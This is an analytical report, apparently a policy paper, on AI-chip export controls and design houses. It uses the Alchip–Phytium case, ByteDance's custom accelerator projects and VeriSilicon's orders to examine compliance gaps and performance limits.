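A design house is better placed than a foundry to check a chip's speed, provided that it works on the whole chip. It can help or hinder checks on the chip's ownership, because it is closer to the client than the foundry is, but in a turnkey deal it also stands between the client and the foundry. If the client deceives the design house, the foundry will receive the false information from a company it has good reason to trust.

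A turnkey design house has reason to ask questions because it sells the chips and can be liable for an unlicensed export. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, and the penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Even where the rules depend on knowledge, BIS can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. BIS also warned in November that foreign companies involved in evading the new rule could be added to the Entity List. Being listed could do more harm than any fine to a design house that depends on American software and on TSMC.

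Commercial incentives can discourage a design house from questioning a client. It loses little by refusing a doubtful client before work begins, but by the time suspicions arise, it may have a large team on the project and be counting on revenue from production. A small firm with one dominant client has the most to lose by asking questions. Under a design-only contract, the design house also has less legal exposure because it ships no chips.

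Foundries have stronger reasons to be cautious. Lin and Harithas found that the January 2025 rule placed the heaviest compliance burden on foundries, and they cite reports that TSMC had stopped sending orders to Chinese sites for packaging, even sites belonging to approved packagers. But the design house has no general duty to tell the foundry everything about the client, which limits what the foundry can act on.

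BIS could narrow this gap by requiring foundries to name the design house's client in their quarterly reports. The design house would then have to put the name in writing, and BIS could compare it with licence applications and other foundries' reports. To cover most of the market, BIS would also have to apply the requirement to approved designers such as Broadcom.

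## Alchip and Phytium: a design house loses its largest client to a US blacklist

In April 2021 Alchip stopped supplying its largest client, the Chinese chip designer Phytium, within days of the United States putting Phytium on the Entity List. Phytium's chips were central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run servers and personal computers, rather than AI accelerators, and the 3A090 limits did not yet exist. But Alchip was the intermediary between Phytium and TSMC, as a design house is in a turnkey deal today, and it relied on what Phytium told it about who would use the chips.

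### What Alchip and TSMC did for Phytium

Phytium designed its own processors, and Alchip handled the last stage of the design. Nakashima and Shih (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* that Alchip also dealt with TSMC on Phytium's behalf. Zafar adds in *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Supercomputer Firm After Report Claimed It Supplied TSMC’s Chips* that Alchip bought the chips from TSMC and supplied them to Phytium.

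Phytium accounted for about 39 per cent of Alchip's revenue in 2020, according to the Taipei Times. Alchip's total revenue that year was $239.6 million (Alchip Technologies, 2022), so Phytium paid it roughly $93 million.

Phytium presented itself as a commercial company, but public business records show that a state-owned electronics group, the city of Tianjin and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin founded it in 2014. The supercomputing centre is a laboratory of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The Commerce Department put both institutions on the Entity List in 2015. Phytium's owners changed over the years, but they often had links to the Chinese military.

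### The report, the listing and the halt

On 7 April 2021, the Washington Post reported on the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which is run by a major general and had been on the Entity List since 1999 for its part in missile proliferation. According to former US officials and Western analysts, the centre's supercomputer simulates the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. These vehicles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and may be able to evade missile defences.

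According to the full text, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) reposted, the centre's scientists wrote in papers from 2018 and 2019 that they had done their calculations on Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips. That is good evidence that a military laboratory had the chips. The papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons, so the claim about the chips' purpose rests mainly on the officials and analysts, many of them anonymous. Nakashima and Shih did not trace a particular shipment from Alchip to the centre. TSMC told them it was not aware of any product it had made for military use.

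A day later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says they were listed because they had bought American goods for work that supported China's military, its military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The article probably did not cause the listing, since a committee from several departments has to vote on each addition, and Zafar reports that the previous administration had already considered a similar step.

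On Tuesday 13 April, Alchip announced that it had halted shipments to Phytium and suspended all production planned for it. It warned that this could cut its 2021 revenue by as much as 25 per cent. By the close of trading on Wednesday, its shares had fallen 34.26 per cent in four sessions, according to stock exchange data in the Taipei Times. That was close to the maximum possible, because the exchange caps a share's fall at 10 per cent a day.

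Investors may also have worried that Alchip could lose other Chinese customers in the same way. The company had secured 35 design contracts, but only half of the customers were outside China.

Alchip still expected its revenue to grow by at least 20 per cent in 2021. Revenue rose 55.4 per cent to a record $372 million, partly because several AI chips for other clients went into mass production. New work replaced Phytium's orders, but by the end of the year Alchip had stopped growing for the moment. Its revenue was $89.2 million in the fourth quarter, compared with about $94 million, at the exchange rate of the time, in the first quarter, before the listing.

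### What Phytium's assurance could establish

Alchip's chief financial officer, Daniel Wang, told the Post that Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use. Phytium had also told Alchip that its clients were civilians and that it made the 1500 and 2000 series for commercial servers and personal computers.

A signed assurance shows that the seller asked about military use and that the client gave a definite answer. If the answer turns out to be false, the seller may have grounds to end the contract and can more easily argue that it did not know of any military use. But the assurance does not prove that the answer is true, because a client that wanted chips for a military laboratory would have a strong reason to sign it.

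Such a promise is even harder to rely on for CPUs. Phytium could truthfully say that it designed a chip for commercial servers, and a military laboratory could then buy the servers. To learn more, Alchip would have needed the names of Phytium's customers and some way to check them, and Wang mentioned neither.

Alchip also had reasons to look further. In a 2018 press release, it said it had worked with "China's National Supercomputing Center", which, according to the Post, had by then been on the Entity List for three years. The business records naming Phytium's founders were in a public database, and the aerodynamics centre's scientists had published their papers. This suggests that Alchip could have learned more by searching public records than it did from the assurance, but it doesn't prove that Alchip knew about the military use.

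BIS has now suspended its affiliates rule. If the rule had applied in 2021, Alchip would have had to do part of that search, by establishing how much of Phytium the Tianjin supercomputing centre still owned.

### How US law reached a sale from Taiwan to China

After the listing, a supplier needed a licence to send Phytium any item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations that BIS enforces. BIS allowed no licence exceptions and reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, so Alchip had little chance of getting a licence. The new requirement exempted only goods already on their way to a port on 8 April.

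These terms cover only items already under US jurisdiction. They clearly covered the American design software that Phytium used, which Nakashima and Shih say Cadence and Synopsys supplied.

It was less clear whether US rules covered a processor made in Taiwan. They could apply if it contained enough controlled American content or fell under a foreign direct product rule. BIS had used such a rule in 2020 to stop TSMC and others from making Huawei's chips, but it did not apply one to Phytium. A Bloomberg report in TechCentral cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that Phytium could keep buying from TSMC.

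When Alchip announced the halt, it was asking its American lawyers whether US export rules covered its products, and it said it would get a permit for Phytium's chips if it needed one.

TSMC also stopped taking new orders from Phytium, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Cho's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium*. TSMC had no legal duty to stop, according to The China Project's *Alibaba’s silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*, but did not want to be seen making chips that might help design weapons for use against Taiwan. Without TSMC, Alchip could not have continued working for Phytium for long, whatever its lawyers concluded.

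US law therefore ended this trade, although it did not clearly forbid it. Both companies depended on American technology, and BIS could have extended the Huawei rule to Phytium at any time. That same month, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul asked for a much broader rule covering every Chinese company that had chips made on a 14-nanometre process or finer.

The case bears on whether design houses give up clients only when the law makes them. Alchip seems to have gone further than the law clearly required, but it acted only once Phytium was on the List. An analyst at the investment firm Sanford Bernstein had given the Post a reason why a supplier would wait, saying of TSMC that a company cannot explain to its shareholders why it gave up legal business in the largest chip market.

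The law became clearer in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) widened the range of foreign-made items that need a licence for 28 Chinese entities already on the List. The law firm Pillsbury compares this change to the Huawei rule, and notes that many ordinary chips now also need a licence if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in China. A design house that knew its client was supplying processors to a centre like the one in the Post's report could no longer assume that chips made in Taiwan needed no licence.

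The listing stopped Alchip's work for Phytium within five days. But the aerodynamics centre had unveiled its supercomputer in May 2016, almost five years earlier, and its scientists had been publishing results from Phytium's chips since 2018. The listing could not recover chips that Phytium already had or had sold on. Other design houses might not react as fast, because Alchip was under unusual pressure from the press, its foundry and its shareholders in the same week.

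### What Taiwan required, then and now

Taiwanese law did not stop the sales to Phytium. After the listing, the economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said that Taiwanese companies had to follow Taiwan's rules and would also comply with the main points of the American ones. Zafar reports that she considered TSMC's business with Alchip lawful. Ou Si-fu, a researcher at a think tank that Taiwan's defence ministry helped found, told the Post that Taiwan's controls were looser than America's and had more loopholes.

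Taiwan restricts exports through a list of goods and a list of foreign entities, and EY's *安永稅務焦點* (2026) notes that the government has revised both often in recent years. In June 2025, Taiwan added 601 names to the entity list, including Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) gives the new total as 10,844. A Taiwanese design house now needs government permission to work for either company. The United States had put Huawei on its own entity list six years earlier.

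Even then, Taiwan did not treat an unauthorised sale of AI chips to China as a crime in itself. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, describes how the authorities therefore had to accuse suspected chip smugglers of falsifying documents when they detained them in May 2026, in the first known case of its kind. In response, the government was considering limiting the processing power of AI chips sold to any customer in China.

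In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States. Taiwan would add AI servers and the newest chips to its controlled goods, and smugglers would face up to five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. In November, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry planned to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule. Taiwan can already control what leaves its own ports, so alignment presumably means restricting the same products and buyers, regardless of the tools used to make the products. The government was still weighing wider controls in December, according to Stan (2026) in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*.

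If the plan takes effect, Alchip or GUC would break Taiwanese as well as American law by shipping a powerful accelerator to a Chinese client without permission. Taiwanese prosecutors would not have to show that US rules covered the chip, a point Alchip was unsure of in 2021.

The plan would do less about a client like Phytium, because a server CPU might well fall below a limit meant for AI chips. Taiwan would then have to put the client on its entity list. In August a Taiwanese researcher urged the government to review the companies that Washington had listed before 2022, to close gaps in Taiwan's controls, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Phytium is one of those companies. The researcher advised against copying every American decision. Design-only contracts may be another gap, because the published plans cover chips and servers,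 not designs.

### From Asian clients to North American ones

Despite losing Phytium, Alchip got 71 per cent of its revenue in 2021 from the Asia-Pacific region, which it counts separately from Japan. This was about $264 million, more than its total revenue in 2020.

Alchip Technologies (2023) reported that in 2022 North America became its largest market for the first time, with 39 per cent of revenue, while the Asia-Pacific share fell to 38 per cent. By 2024 North America provided 86 per cent and China 10 per cent, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026).

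| Year | Total revenue | North American share | Revenue from North America | Revenue from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $372 million | 14% | $52 million | $320 million |
| 2022 | $461 million | 39% | $180 million | $281 million |
| 2024 | $1,618 million | 86% | $1,392 million | $227 million |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares. They show that all of Alchip's growth between 2021 and 2024 came from North America, while its revenue from the rest of the world fell by more than a quarter.

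The Phytium listing can explain only part of this. American cloud companies were ordering far more accelerators by 2024, and Alchip would have wanted their business anyway. Amazon bought $16.5 million of Alchip's shares that year, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The October 2022 controls also made Chinese work riskier for every design house, though Alchip kept some of it. China's 10 per cent share in 2024 came to about $162 million, well above the roughly $93 million Phytium had paid in 2020.

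Changing markets did not make Alchip less dependent on a single client. One customer accounted for 60 per cent of its revenue in 2024, a much larger share than any reported for Phytium. The next year Alchip failed to win that customer's orders, and its revenue fell 39 per cent to $992 million, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Alchip's chief executive, Johnny Shen, said in May 2026 that the company had won the customer back.

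## ByteDance, Broadcom and chips designed to stay under the performance limits

Alchip lost Phytium as a client because the United States put Phytium on the Entity List. ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, may by contrast buy custom accelerators without a US licence if they stay under the performance limits. Since 2024, reporters relying mostly on anonymous sources have linked ByteDance to chip projects at Broadcom, Samsung, Qualcomm and MediaTek.

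### The chip that Reuters described in June 2024

Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that ByteDance and Broadcom were developing an accelerator on a 5-nanometre process, according to The Edge Malaysia's version of the story. They said TSMC would make the chip, which would comply with US export rules, but they did not expect production to start in 2024. One of them said the design was well under way but had not reached tape-out. ByteDance and Broadcom did not respond to requests for comment, and TSMC declined to comment.

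The story does not give the chip's peak speed or die area, and the sources' claim that it would comply cannot be checked without both. The manufacturing process is not enough to tell whether the chip complies, because 3A090 does not limit how advanced the process may be. A 5-nanometre chip can be far above the performance limits or well below them.

Fortune published a more cautious account from a single source. The source said the companies had discussed a 5-nanometre chip but had not reached a deal, and that Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. Engineers may have started work before the companies signed a production contract, or one of the accounts may be wrong about how far the project had got.

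Broadcom has said that ByteDance bought its Tomahawk and Bailly switches, which connect the machines in a data centre. In March 2024 Broadcom told investors that it had gained a new accelerator customer, but didn't name it. ByteDance could have been that customer, or one of the two that Broadcom still had not named in June 2026, but Broadcom has confirmed neither.

ByteDance had good reason to want its own chip. It set aside $2 billion for Nvidia chips in 2023, and its stockpile included the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market and the United States later restricted. A custom chip could also be restricted if the limits change during its design, and it would be harder to sell to anyone else because it suits one client's software.

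### TSMC's halt and the reported suspension

In November 2024, a month after the Sophgo affair came to light, the US government told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for China, according to Taiwan News. The order reportedly covered AI chips made on processes of 7 nanometres or finer. If so, the order would have stopped ByteDance's 5-nanometre chip even if the chip was below every limit in 3A090.

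Before the halt, a Chinese client with an honest design house could expect TSMC to make any chip whose performance figures were low enough, but afterwards accurate figures were no longer sufficient. The due-diligence rule of January 2025 offered a way to get such chips made again, since Broadcom was an approved designer. In practice, the government may have replaced the halt with this rule, because later reports again describe TSMC as free to make slower chips for Chinese clients. But the halt came at a bad time for a project that had been approaching tape-out only months earlier.

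The claim that the project ended comes from posts on the social network X. TweakTown's *ByteDance's custom chip made by Broadcom has been canceled* quotes a user called @Jukanlosreve, who wrote in 2025 that the project "has also been suspended". The post says that US officials were treating chips with HBM as AI chips, and that Chinese customers had been ordering less of TSMC's advanced packaging for months. This explanation fits the rules of the time. TweakTown's headline says the project was canceled, but the post says it was suspended, and the posts cite no document or named source for either.

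Another post by the same user gives more reason for doubt. It ranks Amazon's cloud division as Broadcom's second-largest custom chip customer, although known reports link Amazon's accelerators to Marvell and Alchip. It also puts Broadcom's loss at $2 billion to $3 billion and attributes it to "the TikTok ban", which is separate from chip controls.

Better evidence comes from *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026), which reported in February 2026 that ByteDance had yet to launch its own chip, 20 months after the first story about Broadcom. The 5-nanometre project had therefore probably not reached volume production by then. It remains unconfirmed whether the companies cancelled it, paused it or turned it into something else.

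### Samsung, Qualcomm and MediaTek

ByteDance kept looking for suppliers. The table lists the projects that reporters described in 2026.

| Month | Supplier | Product | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Samsung | SeedChip, an inference accelerator | Manufacturing talks |
| May | Qualcomm | Millions of ASICs, and production of a design ByteDance had finished | Deal reached |
| June | Qualcomm | Other custom chips, possibly for video | Talks |
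| June | Qualcomm | A CPU designed by ByteDance | Planned for early 2027 |
| October | MediaTek | ASICs for data centres | Advanced talks |

Mo and colleagues' sources said that ByteDance expected sample SeedChips by the end of March and planned to make at least 100,000 in 2026, possibly rising to 350,000. The talks with Samsung also covered memory, which was extremely scarce. A ByteDance spokesperson said the information about the project was inaccurate but did not specify which part.

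In May, Singh at Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm, the American smartphone chip designer, would supply ByteDance with millions of ASICs for its AI agent software. Qualcomm would also prepare an existing ByteDance chip design for production. Reuters could not verify the report. A month later, Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say* cited four people who described design work still under discussion. Three of them said the outcome was uncertain. These talks may have concerned different chips from the May deal, but they suggest that parts of the relationship were less settled than the first report implied.

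It is also unclear how many of the millions of chips would be powerful accelerators. One of Reuters' sources said the June talks involved video processing units, which would be an obvious purchase for a company that runs TikTok. Slow video chips would add much less AI computing power than the same number of accelerators.

Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reports that ByteDance was working with Qualcomm partly to secure foundry capacity, so Qualcomm may be useful to ByteDance for more than engineering. ByteDance has plenty of money but cannot easily get advanced wafers made.

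The talks with MediaTek were the latest to become public. ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest custom chip customer after Google, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), although the companies had not agreed on a final contract. Bloomberg was again the source, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to Manoj's *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres* (2026).

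MediaTek has a strong commercial reason to accept the work. Sunil (2026) reports in *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips* that MediaTek expects about $2 billion of AI chip sales in 2026 and wants 15 per cent of an $80 billion market in 2027. That share would be worth about $12 billion, six times its expected 2026 sales. ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, so few other new customers could contribute as much to this target.

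The X posts about Broadcom also mention two other Chinese buyers, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, which had cut its orders for advanced packaging, and Sanechip, whose shipments had stopped after it completed production in early 2025. The posts do not connect either company with a particular design house. Alchip also kept some Chinese work, but its published revenue does not show how much of that work involved accelerators.

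### Qualcomm's standard chips for China

A client can also buy a standard accelerator that its maker has slowed down for the Chinese market. Qualcomm plans to include such chips in its Dragonfly data-centre line, according to *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026). The legal test is the same as for a custom chip, but the commercial risk is different. Qualcomm can sell a standard chip to several Chinese companies, and it bears the loss if the rules change. In a custom project, the client has already paid an engineering fee that it may never recover.

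Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 were earlier accelerators for China. The H20's peak speed was just below the limits, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence anyway because of the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. That August the White House confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from Chinese sales of both chips, as Axios (2025) reported. A supplier can therefore design to the published limits and still need permission if officials decide the chip is too useful. The April requirement also applied to other Nvidia chips with similar bandwidth, and BIS could impose a similar requirement by letter on a custom chip from Broadcom or Qualcomm.

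### How much room the limits leave

A data-centre chip can stay outside 3A090 in three ways. The table gives the highest TPP each allows and the area of advanced logic the chip must have. The last column shows the area the same TPP would take up at the performance density of Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of 15,832 on a die of about 814 mm².

| TPP | Area the rules require | Area at the H200's density |
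|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,600 | No minimum | 82 mm² |
| Just under 2,400 | About 750 mm² | 123 mm² |
| Just under 4,800 | About 3,000 mm² | 247 mm² |

The middle option needs a single die close to the largest a chipmaking machine can print, about 860 mm². The last option needs about four such dies in one package. At the middle limit, the client pays for six times as much silicon as the arithmetic requires.

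A designer could use that extra silicon for fast on-chip memory, video circuits or links to other chips, because all of a logic die's area counts towards the 750 mm², including any memory and network circuits on it. Custom designs are especially well suited to this because the client knows which of these its software needs most. The density rule makes the chip more expensive, but it can also encourage the designer to add features that don't count towards the speed limit.

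### Memory, networking and the number of chips

The H20 shows how useful a chip designed to stay under the performance limits can be. Its TPP is about 15 per cent of the H200's, but the difference in memory is much smaller.

| Published specification | H20 | H200 | H20 as a share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15% |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 68% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 83% |
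| Bandwidth to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |

Memory bandwidth matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. An H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, so one user gets at most 57 tokens a second. The limit for an H200 is 69. Each token takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, and the H20's peak speed is enough for more than 2,000 tokens a second, so its arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time.

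A chip in a data centre can serve many users at once, reading the parameters once for all of them. In this simplified case, the H20 keeps 83 per cent of the H200's speed until it serves about 37 users at a time. Beyond that, its arithmetic speed limits it. The H200 doesn't reach its own arithmetic limit until about 206 users, by which point it is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs, which would make bandwidth even more important. Training processes large batches of text at once, so the H200's greater arithmetic speed usually matters much more there.

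An accelerator below the limits could therefore run a chatbot well but be a poor choice for training a large model. This fits ByteDance's reported plans to use SeedChip for inference and the Qualcomm chips for agent software.

The memory may also be worth having because China cannot freely import the fastest HBM separately, but can get HBM inside an accelerator that is below the limits. The sources on SeedChip do not say which type of memory it would use, but their account of the Samsung talks suggests that ByteDance cared about memory supply as well as manufacturing.

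A buyer can make up for slow chips by networking more of them together. A program divides the model or the work among the chips, which exchange their results. The more chips it uses, the more time it may lose on these exchanges, so fast links are valuable. The original controls of October 2022 limited the speed of a chip's connections, but BIS dropped that limit a year later when it introduced the density test. Reuters' sources said that Qualcomm's work for ByteDance would use technology from AlphaWave Semi, a specialist in high-speed connections that Qualcomm had bought.

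MediaTek can also offer its customers Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, which connects custom accelerators to Nvidia's larger systems. No reports indicate that ByteDance would get it, but the offer shows that much of a cluster's value can come from parts other than the accelerator.

If each SeedChip had the H20's TPP, 100,000 of them would have the combined peak speed of about 15,000 H200s, and 350,000 would match about 52,000 H200s. The 100,000 chips would total 237 million TPP, almost 20 times the level above which BIS restricts the services a foreign data centre provides to Chinese companies. SeedChip's real speed is not public, so these figures only illustrate what many permitted chips could do together.

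Matching a faster chip takes several of these slower ones, which together need more memory, electricity, packaging and network equipment. For example, it takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H200, and together they contain about 640 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the H200. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on chip substrates by 2030, and that Chinese buyers were already competing for them. The House Select Committee on China warned in its *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (January 2026) that selling H200s to China could divert scarce memory from American companies. Slower chips with HBM could divert more memory for the same peak speed.

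### Why ByteDance may need a trusted designer

According to Singh, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm's partners would not break the rules as long as its chips stayed below the performance limits. Quartz (2026) says this of TSMC specifically. That is broadly right about the chip's legal status, but TSMC also has to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is controlled.

A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs such a large die that it would probably exceed the transistor limit, so a trusted designer would have to supply the performance figures. ByteDance cannot be a trusted designer because it is a Chinese company. Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek were all on BIS's first list of trusted designers.

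ByteDance needs a design house's legal status as well as its engineers, and it is unclear who would count as the designer in the reported Qualcomm deal. If Qualcomm only prepares a finished ByteDance design for production, BIS could decide that ByteDance designed the chip, and TSMC would then have no way to clear it under the November rule. If Qualcomm counts as the designer, TSMC can rely on Qualcomm's data sheet.

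Samsung would face a similar problem with SeedChip if ByteDance ordered it directly. When the talks became public in February, Samsung could still have cleared a small enough chip by counting its transistors. That option is now gone, so ByteDance has a reason to bring in an approved design house even if its own engineers could finish the design.

ByteDance could not avoid the licence requirement for a chip above the limits by taking delivery outside China. BIS restated this in guidance on 31 May, which lawyers considered a clarification of existing rules, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). If the chip is below the limits, the requirement does not apply to ByteDance in either Malaysia or Beijing.

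### Compliance, or a gap in the limits

The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* describes the deal as a workaround, but one that is easier to defend politically than selling Nvidia's best chips to China. The opposite reading is that ByteDance and Qualcomm are complying with the rules as intended. BIS chose numerical limits so that companies could tell in advance which chips they may sell, and a design house that stays below them cannot fairly be accused of evasion.

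This second reading has a good case behind it if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting the best chips. ByteDance would receive an accelerator with less than a sixth of the H200's peak speed and pay for much more silicon than the work requires. It may also have to spend more on software, because its engineers would be writing for an unfamiliar chip. And unlike the front companies that worry Congress, ByteDance does not need to hide its identity. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, for example, concerned a loophole in the foundry rule that might let high-end chips reach China.

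But the H20 licence requirement is strong evidence that the published limits were incomplete. US officials decided that the chip's memory and connections justified a licence even though it was below those limits. If BIS still thinks so, a custom chip with similar features should concern it just as much. The January 2026 licensing policy also includes memory bandwidth, but only as a condition for reviewing chips that already need a licence.

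US policy has since moved towards allowing stronger chips. According to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed to Congress in July 2026 that Chinese companies had bought some H200s. He described them as "very few shipments". The government's approval of H200 sales makes it difficult to call a much slower custom chip a dangerous loophole.

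The stronger objection is that the rules don't cap how many of these chips China can buy. BIS can limit how many H200s it licenses, and its policy caps shipments to China, but a custom chip below the performance limits needs no licence. ByteDance could order 100,000 or a million if a foundry had the capacity. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) describes a proposal to hold China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's, which limits on individual chips cannot guarantee, however low they are.

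If the US government adopted such a goal, it would also have to count the slower chips. Design houses would be a sensible place to start, because under a turnkey contract Qualcomm or MediaTek would know the speed of ByteDance's chip and how many it had delivered. BIS could require the design house to report the combined TPP of the chips delivered to each client. The reports would miss chips that ByteDance ordered directly from a foundry, but the November rule has made such orders much harder to fill.

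## Where Chinese clients turn when foreign design houses are closed to them

ByteDance can still negotiate with Qualcomm and MediaTek for chips below the performance limits. A Chinese client that wants a faster chip, or that no foreign design house will accept, has to look for a designer in China. The American chip industry argues that controls drive customers to other suppliers. If so, refusing these clients would move the work rather than stop it. But the client would need both a Chinese firm to design its accelerator and a manufacturer willing to make it, and by 2026 designers were much easier to find than manufacturers.

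### Chinese design teams

China's largest internet companies have their own chip engineers. Alibaba owns the chip unit T-Head, Baidu has a subsidiary that designs its Kunlun accelerators, and ByteDance has reportedly finished at least one design itself. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, describes these companies as pursuing ASICs rather than Nvidia's general-purpose graphics processors. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, reports that the firms training China's leading AI models are doing the same. They need more computing power to run their models, US controls limit their access to Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's alternatives have limited capacity and weaker software.

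An in-house team can replace a foreign design house, but it still needs a foundry. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies still relied on Samsung or TSMC when the November 2026 rule arrived.

Clients without their own chip design team can hire a Chinese design house. The largest is VeriSilicon (芯原股份) of Shanghai, which designs chips, licenses circuit blocks and buys finished wafers for its clients. Brite Semiconductor is smaller, and counts SMIC, China's largest foundry, as a shareholder and supplier.

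### VeriSilicon's orders

VeriSilicon's revenue was 3.15 billion yuan (about $470 million) in 2025, and 64 per cent of it came from AI computing, up from 56 per cent in 2024. The company gave these figures in July 2026 in reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about its accounts (VeriSilicon, 2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 3.18 billion yuan, slightly more than in all of 2025 (芯原股份, *2026年第三季度报告*, 2026). New orders have grown much faster than revenue.

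| Period | New orders, yuan | Share for AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1.59 billion | 65% |
| 1 October to 25 December 2025 | 2.49 billion | Over 84% |
| 1 January to 29 April 2026 | 8.24 billion | 91% |
| 30 April to 30 October 2026 | 8.93 billion | About 75% |

The last row is VeriSilicon's totals for the year to 30 October minus the figures for January to April. The AI share for summer 2025 comes from the South China Morning Post, and the autumn figures come from an unaudited VeriSilicon announcement. "AI computing" covers more than data-centre accelerators, since the company also designs AI chips for phones, cars and glasses. But data-processing chips, mainly AI ASICs, made up more than 81 per cent of its backlog in September.

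VeriSilicon's three largest design clients of 2025 were all new that year, and together they paid it 330 million yuan, more than a third of its design revenue. This looks like what would happen if foreign design houses were turning Chinese clients away.

A simpler explanation for the boom is that demand for custom accelerators was rising everywhere, including at design houses that had no clients to gain from refusals elsewhere. Broadcom's AI chip sales more than tripled in the year to August 2026. VeriSilicon's orders grew at a similar pace, with the first ten months of 2026 bringing in 2.9 times as much as the whole of 2025. VeriSilicon does not name its clients, but not all of them are Chinese. More than a quarter of its revenue in 2026 has come from outside mainland China, and its accounts list one large client gained in 2025 in the risk group for American companies. The November rule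 can't have caused the orders, because they came before it.

Brite's results show no sign of a rush of clients refused by foreign design houses either. Its gross margin fell from 25 per cent in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025, according to the comparison in VeriSilicon's reply to the exchange. A design house with more clients than it could serve would normally be able to charge more, although a few large, low-margin projects could also explain the fall.

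VeriSilicon is also still small. Its whole backlog of 18.6 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, is less than 25% of what Broadcom earned from custom accelerators in one quarter.

### Foreign wafers for a Chinese design house

More than 15 billion yuan of that backlog is for producing chips rather than designing them. VeriSilicon earned 736 million yuan from production in the third quarter, and at that rate those orders would take about five years to clear. The company says production orders normally take six to 18 months, depending partly on when its foundries have room. To finish within 18 months, it would have to more than triple its quarterly production.

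Much of this work has depended on factories abroad. At the end of 2025 VeriSilicon had paid its suppliers 467 million yuan in advance, of which 401 million, or 86 per cent, had gone to three wafer suppliers outside mainland China (芯原, 2026, second part of the reply). The reply doesn't name them, but it gives one supplier's registered capital as NT$280.5 billion, which matches TSMC's. Foreign wafers could make up a much smaller share of VeriSilicon's total purchases, because it pays in advance only when an order exceeds its credit limit with the supplier. Still, over half of its design revenue in 2026 has come from chips on processes of 7 nanometres or finer, for which the choice of foundries in China is very limited.

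The November rule makes this dependence a legal problem. VeriSilicon has its headquarters in Shanghai, so BIS cannot make it a trusted designer, and a foreign foundry can no longer clear its chips based on their transistor count. If VeriSilicon counts as the designer, this applies even when its client is American. A Chinese company that hires Qualcomm, by contrast, gets a trusted designer as well as the engineering. A client that chooses a Chinese design house is now largely limited to Chinese foundries.

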